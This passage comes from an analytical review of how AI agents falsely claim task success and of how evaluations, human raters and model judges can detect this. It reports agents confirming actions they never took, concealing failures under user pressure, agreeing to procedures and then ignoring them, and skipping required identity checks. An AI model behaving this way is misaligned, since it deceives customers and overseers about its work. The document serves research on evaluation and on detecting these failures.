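The 22.8% comes mostly from unusual requests. In a fifth of the tasks, the user forced the model to choose an answer, and in another fifth, the user pressed it to conceal the failure. In the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, false success reached 85.0% when the user forced a choice. Forced choices accounted for about 102 of these models' 171 false successes under the basic instructions. Requests to conceal the failure produced most of the rest, and the rate was near zero when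 the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. When a user insists on a choice, the model may be giving in to pressure, and some readers would call its answer a guess rather than a claim of success.

So these models rarely reported a visible error as a success without some pressure from the user. But most of the tasks took a single step, and an agent in a long run may have to notice one error among hundreds of tool results. The benchmark also contains no tasks in which the tool worked, so it can't show whether the four-field form makes agents too reluctant to report real success. Zhu and colleagues don't report agreement between independent annotators, and the annotators would have been able to tell from the form which instructions the model had received.

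### Agreeing to one method and using another

Users sometimes care about how an agent does a task as well as the result. An auditor may want an assistant to open every file separately and not run a script over all of them. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied whether models that agree to such a procedure follow it. The gap is

$$\text{CG} = \text{VCR} - \text{ACR},$$

where VCR is the share of sessions in which the model says it will comply and ACR is the share in which the log of tool calls shows that it did.

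In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. With the default wording, none followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times but used a batch command instead. Removing the batch command raised compliance to about 75%, and a single correction from the user fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

The default wording matters a great deal. Shin summarises it as "check these files". If the model was told nothing clearer, a batch command would break no rule, although Claude's agreement suggests that it had some procedure to agree to. When the request said not to read the files in a batch, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 93% of cases and Mistral Small in 90%, but Llama 3.3 70B complied in only 10% and GPT-4o never did. So the broad claim that all the models ignore procedures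 rests on the least explicit request.

Other tasks give firmer evidence. The models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of the sessions that required it, but found and masked personal information before analysing a text in only 4% of the sessions that required that, although they had no batch command to use as a shortcut. Shin suggests that training rewards a detailed explanation but not the correct order of steps. That would explain the difference, but the experiments don't examine training rewards directly.

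Shin also offers a theorem that such gaps are undetectable from text. If $b$ is what the agent did and $y$ is what it wrote, the theorem says that no function of $y$ can recover

$$b - \mathbb{E}[b \mid y],$$

the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict. This is true, but it follows almost from the definition, and it doesn't tell us how large that part is. The underlying result from information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

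$$I(b; g(y)) \le I(b; y),$$

meaning that a reader $g$ can't extract more information about the behaviour than the text contains. If agents wrote differently when they broke a procedure, the text could contain a lot.

Advani's word counter reached an AUROC of 0.83, which would be impossible if false and true claims read exactly alike, so text can contain useful information about failure. The word counter detected failed tasks, not broken procedures, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it counts against Shin's broader conclusion that no reader of text could detect such gaps reliably. In Shin's own data, model judges that saw only the text chose the right one of three categories 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But Shin is right that when an agent would write the same confirmation whether or not it had changed the booking, no reader can tell from that sentence which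 happened. Training the word counter also required database results.

Shin and Advani each worked alone, so sole authorship is no reason to prefer one paper to the other. A second researcher might have questioned Shin's default wording or how broadly the theorem applies. Shin has released the tasks and data, so other researchers can repeat the experiments with clearer instructions and newer models than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

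### Mistake or misreport?

An agent that falsely claims success may have examined the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion, which a developer would address with better perception or clearer error messages. It may instead have detected the failure and reported success anyway, which would call for different incentives. Or it may have written its usual closing message without working out whether the task had succeeded, which would call for a compulsory check.

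In a study by Zhu and colleagues, false claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8% when only the instructions changed and the models saw the same errors. Missing information therefore can't explain most of those false claims. The models seem to have misreported under pressure from the user.

The robot results better fit an agent that claims success without checking. The images usually showed the failure, and GPT-6 Astra recognised it when shown them in a fresh context, but as an agent it had usually announced success without looking again. The working agent may still not have registered the failure, since its long history of plans and actions could have influenced it, whereas the fresh copy only had to judge the scene.

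A model's written reasoning offers further clues. If the reasoning notes that a refund failed but the reply reports that it succeeded, the agent has misreported. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning more often contained an argument that the action must have worked, which looks like a mistake. But written reasoning isn't a complete record of what produced the reply, and a model could write a justification for a claim it was going to make anyway.

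When a model's weights are public, researchers could also probe for an internal signal of failure just before the agent claims success and test whether changing that signal changes the claim.

A simpler experiment would work with any model. Researchers could stop a failed run just before the closing message and make two copies. One would write to the customer as usual, and the other would answer a neutral question about what the database now contains, without making new tool calls. If the second correctly said that the booking was still for Friday while the first confirmed Saturday, the information was available and the agent had failed to report it. If both said Saturday, the agent was probably mistaken about the booking. Repeating this over many failures would give a separate rate for each fault, which none of these studies provides.

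## Do users, raters and model judges notice the failure?

In one test of customer-service agents, a simulated shopper asked how many T-shirt options a store had, then asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size small, V-neck and polyester. The agent listed the options and reported that both changes were complete, but one of the orders had not changed. The shopper left satisfied, three people who read the conversation gave it an average of 5.5 out of 7, and two model judges gave it 7.

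*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports this case in an audit of how companies often choose between agents. A program simulates customers, a model judge scores the conversations, and the company releases the agent with the higher score. To test whether these scores agree with the verifiable reward in tau2-bench, the three Amazon researchers ran 25 agent configurations from six developers on the retail and airline tasks, producing about 3,700 transcripts.

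### Satisfied raters, failed tasks

Three people also rated 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer and the agent had said to each other, and didn't know which agent it was or whether the task had succeeded. They found 40 conversations satisfying (5 or more), and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, compared with 86 of all 150 (57.3%). A satisfying rating therefore didn't help predict whether the customer got what they asked for.

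With only 40 satisfying conversations in the sample, the true failure rate for such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 73%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is firmer evidence. It was −0.15, so a strong positive link is very unlikely. The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back, but none of these scores predicted success much better. Of the conversations they rated as helpful, 63% had failed. The five scores mostly rose and fell together, so they are not independent evidence.

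The raters weren't careless, since they agreed well with one another and had been told to rate the feeling of being served and ignore the mechanics. The study therefore shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to success, but not that people would miss these failures if asked to look for them. Some satisfaction with a failed task may even be reasonable, since an agent can fail in tau2-bench by granting a customer something the company's rules forbid.

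### What the raters reacted to

The 150 conversations covered twelve versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, all with the same prompt and tools. Eight worked normally, and the researchers crippled the other four by limiting the length of replies or the number of steps or errors allowed. The average reward fell from 0.66 in the best group of versions to 0.05 in the crippled group, but the raters' satisfaction fell only from about 3.8 to 3.3. Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction as nearly flat.

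The crippled versions differ in a way that the averages don't show. The last two columns give the scores of two model judges. The "auditor" is given the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, while the "shopper" is given only the conversation.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Human raters | Auditor | Shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working versions | 62–68% | 3.24–4.67 | 4.07–4.50 | 4.32–4.87 |
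| Very short replies | 20% | 2.94 | 2.27 | 3.68 |
| Very short replies, 12 steps at most | 2% | 3.12 | 2.38 | 4.05 |
| Shortest replies, stops at first error | 0% | 2.69 | 1.65 | 3.85 |
| Normal replies, 6 steps at most | 0% | 4.64 | 2.70 | 4.87 |

The human raters scored all three versions with shortened replies below every working version. They gave the six-step version almost the highest score in the table, although it never completed a task. A length limit can cut a message off in the middle, which any reader can see. A step limit ends the conversation before the agent has acted, but each message is complete and sounds helpful. The raters seem to have noticed broken sentences but not that tasks were left undone, though the exact scores are unreliable because each version had only about a dozen rated conversations. The auditor marked down all four impaired versions.

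### A judge that can see the tool calls

The auditor's instructions put compliance with company policy and resolution of the customer's problem ahead of efficiency and politeness. The shopper had to play an ordinary customer and say how the chat felt. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main model in both roles. Across the 25 agents, they compared as follows:

| | Auditor | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among all conversations | 40.2% | 40.2% |
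| Failures among conversations it approved | 20.0% | 32.7% |
| AUROC for telling success from failure | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Failure was half as likely when the auditor approved. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it can see, not on how capable it is. That is plausible, but the auditor and the shopper also answered different questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the question. A judge that saw only the conversation might do better than the shopper if it had to decide whether the problem was solved, and a judge that saw the tool calls might do worse than the auditor if it had to rate its feelings.

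The shopper's approval did carry a little information. The failure rate of 32.7% is lower than 40.2%, and with thousands of conversations the difference is unlikely to be chance. In a smaller experiment with two different user simulators, 68% and 79% of all conversations failed, compared with 53% and 70% of those the shopper approved. The AUROC of 0.49 covers the whole range of scores, while these rates depend only on the approval cutoff. The claim that satisfaction carries no information at all therefore depends mainly on the results from human raters.

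The shopper's scores partly reflected the customer's temperament. Agents succeeded equally often with two groups of simulated customers, anxious ones and sceptical bargainers, but the shopper's average scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

An auditor that sees the tool calls can still reach the wrong verdict. In the T-shirt conversation, the auditor gave full marks even though only 12 of the 13 expected tool calls were right. Among the 150 conversations that people rated, 48% of those the auditor approved had failed, modestly below the 57% failure rate for the whole sample.

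### Why another study found weaker judges

Advani's best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on tau2-bench, compared with the auditor's 0.73, even though most of Advani's prompts included the tool calls. But Advani's judges had a harder task, because Advani left out every run in which the agent admitted failure, and the judges had to tell false claims of success from true ones. The auditor's test included runs in which the agent said that it couldn't help, which are much easier to recognise as failures.

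A short calculation shows that both results can be true. If a share $q$ of the failures are false successes, the AUROC for all failures is the weighted average

$$A_{\text{all}} = q\,A_{\text{false}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{other}},$$

where $A_{\text{false}}$ is the AUROC for false successes alone and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the AUROC for the remaining failures. In Advani's airline and retail runs, $q$ was about 0.47. A judge that scored 0.64 on false successes would reach 0.73 overall if it scored 0.81 on the rest, which is not a demanding figure for failures that the agent often admits.

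Advani also used older models as judges, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and most of the prompts asked only whether the agent had completed the task. Advani's detectors read transcripts that cut off each tool result after 300 characters. If the judges read the same shortened transcripts, they could have missed the line that revealed the failure. Nobody has run the newer auditor on false successes alone, so its advantage on the hardest cases is unknown.

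### Ranking agents and training them

A judge that often misjudges single conversations can still rank agents well, because many of its mistakes cancel out when averaged. The auditor's ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by verifiable reward. In the 211 pairs of agents whose rewards differed by at least 0.1, the auditor preferred the worse agent less than 1% of the time.

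Companies usually have to choose between agents of more similar quality. Among the 87 pairs that differed by less than 0.1, the auditor preferred the worse agent in 31%, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging four judges gave the same error rate because they tended to make the same mistakes. For example, two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both ranked GPT-5.4 second, although it came seventh by reward. Judges can also favour agents from their own model family. Relative to other agents, Claude agents scored 0.75 points out of 7 higher with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge than with GPT-5.5.

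The 31% probably overstates the judge's own error. Each agent's reward comes from a limited number of conversations and has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.06, so the reward may rank some close pairs in the wrong order. The two measures disagreed on 45% of pairs less than 0.05 apart, as one would expect if neither could separate them.

The shopper was wrong about only 10% of the clearly different pairs, so agents that people would enjoy talking to tend to be more competent. Satisfaction is therefore a tolerable way to choose between a strong agent and a weak one. Training a model to maximise satisfaction is riskier, because the model can learn to please raters without completing more tasks. Bodhwani and colleagues warn against it for this reason, but they didn't test this by training a model.

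The warning needs a qualification, because raters in preference training normally compare two replies to the same message, so a customer's anxiety or impatience affects both equally. This removes one source of noise in this study's satisfaction ratings, but the rater still can't check the result. The Mistral 7B experiments by Shaikh and colleagues fit the warning, since preference training made the model's acknowledgements more frequent but less well matched to people's.

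### What changes when users check the result

The raters in GAUGE read other people's conversations. Users know what they wanted, so they might be harder to fool. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with agents that operate a web browser. For 74 existing tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra played users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise, who each put the task in their own words. Nine models then attempted the tasks. About half of the tasks required the agent to act on a replica of a real website, for example by sending an email or booking a stay, and a program could check the result.

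After each attempt, the simulated user judged whether the task was done. On the website tasks, it judged again after seeing what had actually changed on the site. Of 800 failed attempts, it judged 56% done when the agent finished but only 27% after seeing the changes, which corrected its mistake in about 230 cases.

Some of the remaining 27% may not have been mistakes. In one task, an older user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped without sending the offer, and the user rated it 5 out of 5. The checker recorded a failure because the original task required sending the offer. Li and colleagues examined 343 website attempts that scored lower than the same task in its original wording, and found that 138 had ended early because the user had asked for a draft, a review or the chance to finish the job personally. An agent that follows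 such a request has tracked the conversation better than its score indicates.

False reports explain part of what was left. In the other 205 attempts, users thought the task was done 55% of the time when the agent's final message misreported the outcome, and 41% of the time when it didn't. Users seem able to assume success even when the agent says nothing false, although attempts with false reports may have differed in other ways.

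Users were also sometimes stricter than the checker. They gave fully completed tasks the top rating only 63% of the time, compared with 84% when the agent had received the original wording. One user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The answer met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5. Users can see an inappropriate answer in the conversation, but not that the agent never sent an email.

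All these users were the same language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with different profiles. They also had the full original instruction, which made it easier to remember the request. Real people might trust an agent more or less than the model did, so the fall from 56% to 27% is better evidence that checking helps than of how often people are fooled.

### How people miss incoherence

Real people can overlook much cruder failures than an unchanged order. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. In one study, the pairs looked for differences between their copies, and in another they discussed which of the five they would like to spend a day with. The researchers secretly crossed each conversation four times, for 30 seconds each, with that of another pair discussing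 a different cartoon. The stranger's messages appeared under the same label, "Partner".

The researchers described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, who all expected the person to notice. After their conversations, study participants could win $3 by correctly saying whether they had received someone else's messages. Between 27% and 42% said no, depending on the study and how strictly the researchers selected the cases. The strictest selection included only conversations with an obvious sign, such as a sudden mention of a celebrity who wasn't in the cartoon.

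The true share who missed the crossings may be higher. In the control groups, nobody's conversation was crossed, but 6 of 20 people said that it had been. Across both studies, 21 of 34 people with crossed conversations (62%) gave the right answer. If those who noticed nothing guessed "crossed" as often as the control groups did, the share $d$ who really noticed satisfies

$$0.62 = d + 0.30\,(1-d),$$

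which gives a $d$ of about 0.45. With groups this small the estimate is rough, but it suggests that fewer than half noticed.

Outside judges did far better. Four people who knew about the experiment read the transcripts and recognised 35 of the 40 crossed ones, so the evidence was clear to people who were looking for it. This fits the GAUGE result, where raters had instructions to attend to something else, and suggests that asking people whether a task is done would reveal more than asking whether they are happy. However, false confirmations may be harder to detect than crossed conversations, because the transcript may not contain evidence of the error.

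Galantucci and Roberts suggest several reasons why people miss incoherence. Listeners normally assume that a remark is relevant and work out what the speaker meant, so they may find an explanation for an odd message before they become suspicious. Weizenbaum saw the same thing in people who found a purpose behind "Tell me about boats". People also talk to maintain a relationship, and asking a partner to explain a strange remark can be awkward. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments didn't test them separately.

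People also miss the failure in chatbots because checking answers takes effort. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models in three rounds. Evaluators often failed to distinguish qualities they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the denser tasks may not have been the only cause.

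Good wording used to be a more useful cue, because older chatbots' wording usually showed that they were machines. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges compared a person with a machine and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. When a model can pass for a person, people apply the assumptions they make about one another, including that someone who can talk sensibly about a request has probably understood it.

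### Can tests made for people work for models?

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examine that assumption formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start by arguing that exams work for people, despite covering a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to detect the mistake.

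Let an interpretation $f$ of a concept mark every possible example as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, a keystone set is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Longrightarrow\ f = f^*.$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside $F_h$, in which case the model can answer all of those questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

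They conclude that such tests are valid for models if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because a test also works if a model's errors are unlike people's, as long as the test happens to catch them. So the argument doesn't invalidate every human exam, but someone has to check each one.

The argument applies to conversation too. If a travel agent says "So you leave a day later than planned", we can be fairly sure they understood the change, because a person who had missed it would hardly ever say that. A language model can say the same thing and still book the old day, which a person who had just explained the change correctly would rarely do.

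In one study, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. When they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples and failed about 40% of tasks that required producing or editing one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

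A forum reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Both points are fair. A definition is a keystone only if people who can give it nearly always understand the concept, and Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples, not measurements. They tried adding correctly classified examples to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they then required ten more correct answers before crediting a model with understanding, and a model right 90% of the time on each question would pass only about 35% of the time.

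The reply's third objection is that the paper doubles its error rates, so that guessing counts as 100%. This is true of the classification task, where the published rate is 55% and the actual error rate is about 28%. The reply also halves the 40% error rates for producing and editing examples, to 20%, but the paper reports scaling only the classification values, so these two rates should not be halved.

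The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these errors. Fewer errors would not settle the argument, which is about what we can infer from a correct answer. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues separate two views that people often confuse: that understanding consists of good performance, and that good performance is only evidence of something inside the system. They imagine one program that looks up how far an object falls in a table of observations and is right 83% of the time, and another that computes the distance from a physical law, ignores air resistance and is right 76% of the time. Which program understands falling better depends on which of the two views one takes.

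If comprehension means state tracking, then changing the right orders is part of comprehension. Saying that the orders have changed is only evidence of comprehension, and we learned to make that inference from people. The forum reply is right that the inference sometimes fails for people too. Neither the paper nor the reply shows how much more often it fails for models, because that would require giving people and models the same tasks.

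## How can a test keep good wording from counting as comprehension?

A test can keep good wording from counting as comprehension if an agent that has lost track of the conversation can't pass it, however well its replies read. Suppose an airline is testing a booking agent. In one test conversation, a customer asks for a Friday flight to Lisbon, gives the other details, and later suggests flying on Saturday instead. The airline can build the test from a few parts, each of which stops a different kind of agent from passing without following what the customer says.

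### Comparing the database with the right answer

The first part ignores the agent's manner and looks at the booking. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of tau2-bench, gave each run the reward

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor comes from comparing final databases, as in tau2-bench. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund, and 0 otherwise.

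Checking the final database works only if the task has exactly one right outcome. If the instructions don't say which card the customer wants to use, two competent agents can leave different databases, and one of them will fail. Yao and colleagues drafted each task, ran GPT-4 Turbo on it, looked for ambiguities and revised the wording. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the model rarely or never solved. For the Lisbon flight, the customer's instructions would have to specify the route, cabin, card and baggage, and what to do if the Saturday flight is full.

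### Repeating each conversation

An agent that guesses the day will sometimes be right, so the airline should run each conversation several times. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, averaged over tasks. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75, and pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, an estimate that is too high on average.

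Programmers often report pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 1, because any four of them must include a success. That measure suits a programmer who can try four solutions and keep the one that works, but an airline customer doesn't have that option.

In the original study, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of solving every task, it would have solved only about 2% of them eight times in a row. The model must have solved some tasks almost always and others seldom, so the results for each task are worth reading alongside the average.

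### Two conversations that differ in one message

Repeating a test doesn't catch an agent that is consistently wrong for half of its customers. An agent that always books the first day the customer mentions would pass every run in which the customer decides to stay with Friday. The airline can catch this by writing two versions of each conversation, one in which the customer keeps the first day and one in which the customer changes it.

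Dokme and Heck's template for paired conversations is easy to adapt. The two conversations differ only in the last message, which asks the agent either to apply the most recent change or to ignore it. Neither version of that message names a day, so the agent can't copy the answer from it. The agent gets credit only if it books Saturday when asked to apply the change and Friday when asked to ignore it.

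The table shows what five invented agents would score on average, assuming that their runs are independent.

| Agent | Single conversations | pass^4 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the customer and books nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always books the first day mentioned | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always books the latest day mentioned | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks one of the two days at random | 50% | 6% | 25% |
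| Follows the customer, but fails to book one time in four | 75% | 32% | 56% |

Pairs expose the two agents with a fixed habit, which repetition misses. Repetition is harder on the random agent, which still gets a quarter of the pairs right. If an agent follows the customer in a share $u$ of pairs and guesses in the rest, its pair score is

$$P = u + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{4P-1}{3}.$$

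The largest Llama model scored 72% in Dokme and Heck's study. It would therefore have used the instruction in about 63% of pairs if it guessed in the rest, and in 72% if it made a fixed choice in the rest.

The two versions of a test item should differ in only one respect. *DecisionTraceBench* (2026), which uses recorded conversations between several people, also gives credit only when a system gets both versions right. Several of the audio systems it tested did so for only about 1% to 15% of the pairs. But a failed pair could have several causes, because the speakers' roles can change along with the decision, and the system must also work out who said what and when.

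### The same request in one message

An agent that books the wrong flight may have lost track of what the customer wanted, or it may be bad at booking flights. To tell which, the airline can run a control that gives the agent only the final request, in a single turn. If the agent fails the control about as often as it fails the full conversation, the airline has no evidence that the conversation caused the failures.

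A test can run the control as many times as the conversation and compare success rates task by task. If it ran the control only once and threw out every task the agent failed, it would keep some hard tasks that the agent happened to solve, and the agent's later failures on them would look as if it had lost track of the conversation.

Scoring the database also covers actions that a test of only the final reply can miss, because a booking the agent made three messages earlier is still in the database at the end.

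### What the agent says and what it did

The airline should also record the agent's own account of what it did, ideally in a status field as well as in its message to the customer. Each run then falls into one of four cells.

| | Booking is right | Booking is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | True success | False success |
| Agent doesn't claim success | Unreported success | Admitted or silent failure |

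Publishing all four counts lets readers work out the false share of failures and the false share of claims, which can differ several-fold.

A wrong final state doesn't make every claim false, as the forbidden refund showed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one, which helps to sort out such cases. The last column of the next table adds what each combination means for the agent's claim.

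| Task calls for a change | Agent makes a change | Im's label | "I've made the change" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct action | True, if the details are right |
| Yes | No | Missed action | False |
| No | Yes | Premature commitment | True, but the change was forbidden |
| No | No | Correct refusal | False |

The check is crude because booking Friday instead of Saturday would count as a correct action. It supplements the full database comparison but can't replace it.

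Im used the check to examine model judges in 2,160 tau2-bench runs. When a judge read the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of runs. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that passed everything would agree with itself every time. In 11 runs, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, and giving it the policy or the full transcript didn't help. The simple check caught all 11, but it starts with the information that no change was due, which is most of the answer. A stronger judge passed six of the 11. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

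### Running agents that ought to fail

Before relying on the score, the airline should test it on agents it knows are bad, as the GAUGE researchers did with their crippled versions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks in the original study. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the database should often stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Repeating the trials doesn't help, because the idle agent scores 38% at any value of $k$. An agent that printed out all the data scored slightly higher, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because some tasks also check for a short piece of text, such as "4".

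Both versions of the Lisbon conversation require a booking, so an agent that does nothing would score zero. The airline also needs tasks in which the agent should refuse, or an agent that grants every request would score well. It can pair a customer who is entitled to a refund with one who isn't. An agent that does nothing would then be right about half of the customers but would fail every pair, because one customer in each pair is owed a refund.

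Three further checks would suit this test. One hides the customer's last message from the agent, which should lower the pair score to 25% or less. Another disconnects the booking tool but leaves the agent's replies alone, which should lower the score to zero. A third makes the replies warmer or curter without changing the tool calls, which should leave the score unchanged. If the score does change, it still depends partly on wording.

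### The right booking by the wrong route

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee a good run, since an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how common such "corrupt successes" are, where a run reaches the correct final state but breaks the rules on the way.

Three models attempted tau-bench tasks four times each. GPT-5 then judged every run, with access to the policy, the reference answer and the complete transcript. A success still counted only if it passed six checks: the agent had to follow the policy, describe the policy accurately, make claims that matched its tool calls, report data that matched what the tools returned, respect the customer's stated preferences, and answer direct questions. Each arrow in the table runs from the ordinary score to the score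 after these checks.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, success rate | 79% → 58% | 61% → 27% | 68% → 16% |
| Airline, success rate | 60% → 44% | 48% → 30% | 40% → 9% |
| Retail, pass^4 | 58% → 24% | 31% → 4% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline, pass^4 | 44% → 18% | 28% → 6% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the counted successes were corrupt. On retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi by the ordinary score but lost to it after the checks. All three models received a perfect score for tone in both domains, so tone did not distinguish the model with the fewest corrupt successes from the one with the most.

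Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The judge raised few false alarms, but reading only flagged runs doesn't show how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it assessed its own runs as well as those of the other two models. One of GPT-5's recurring faults was saying it would go ahead after a customer confirmed an action, then never sending the tool call. The simulated customer sometimes contributed by confirming an action and ending the conversation in the same message, which stopped the agent from acting and could produce an accidental success.

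In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found violations even more often. Their program, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check each run against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect reward on tau2-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

Many of these violations were trivial. In 128 of Claude's 140 runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. That violation alone could account for nearly all of the 83%. In another run, a customer named Sophia suspected she had booked overlapping flights. The agent found her seven reservations, cancelled the two she chose, and remarked that her itinerary "now makes more sense". AgentPex flagged this as a forbidden subjective comment. It also faulted the agent for not looking up the reservations again afterwards,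 but that step came from a model's predicted plan and may not have been a company rule. Other violations were serious, such as the seven instances in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check.

### Which violations matter?

A test can tie each rule to a reason for having it. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 53 "rule cards" for banks, insurers and other regulated services, each linking a cited regulation to the evidence that a run should contain. For example, if a customer reports an error orally and a US bank needs written confirmation, the bank must say so and give the address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one told the customer this. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the right result, and 13.8% did so while also following the required procedure.

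These figures depend heavily on how the researchers scored the procedure. A run failed if it missed any requirement, however minor. In one comparison, GPT-5.4's rate of full success fell from 20.8% to 0.8% when the agent could submit cases itself instead of leaving that to other software. The rate was 18.3% once Yu and colleagues removed the checks that concerned only how cases were submitted. An expert also agreed with only 70% of the judge's decisions to pass a procedure, on the runs the researchers had used to develop the judge.

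A test's purpose should determine its rules. If the airline wants to know whether the agent followed the conversation, the relevant violations are a booking that ignores a stated preference, a price that no tool returned, or a claim about an action the agent never took. Most of the violations that Cao and colleagues confirmed in the airline runs involved breaking or misstating company policy, and an agent can misquote the baggage rules even when it follows the customer perfectly. These policy violations made up 65% of GPT-5's total, 78% of Kimi's and 51% of Mistral's.

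An airline deciding whether to release the agent would need to consider more than comprehension. It could fail any run with an unauthorised change, a skipped identity check or a missing legal notice, and count formatting errors separately. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk. Sharma and colleagues add that developers who receive alerts for every stray remark will soon stop reading them, and that overlapping rules can penalise a single mistake twice.

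### Simulated customers

A fixed script keeps the two conversations in a pair identical, but it has no answer to a question its writer didn't foresee. Most tests therefore use a language model as the customer, which introduces errors. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), reviewers checked simulated customers by hand and found errors that made the task impossible in 12% of retail conversations, 13% of airline conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. If such errors occur at random, a flawless agent would score about 88% on a single run of the retail tasks and have a pass^4 of only about 60%.

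Simulated customers are also too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 tau-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with models. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as the customer, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote a short message in 1.0% of turns, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give their details up front. This matters particularly for a test of state tracking, because if the customer says everything in the first message, the conversation is no different from the single-turn control.

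Some of the gap in success rates between human and simulated users comes from people's mistakes. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a 61% success rate on tau2-bench with human users and 70% with a plain GPT-5.4 Mini simulator. Excluding failures attributed to the user or the test environment raised the rates to 75% and 81%, which narrowed the gap from nine points to six.

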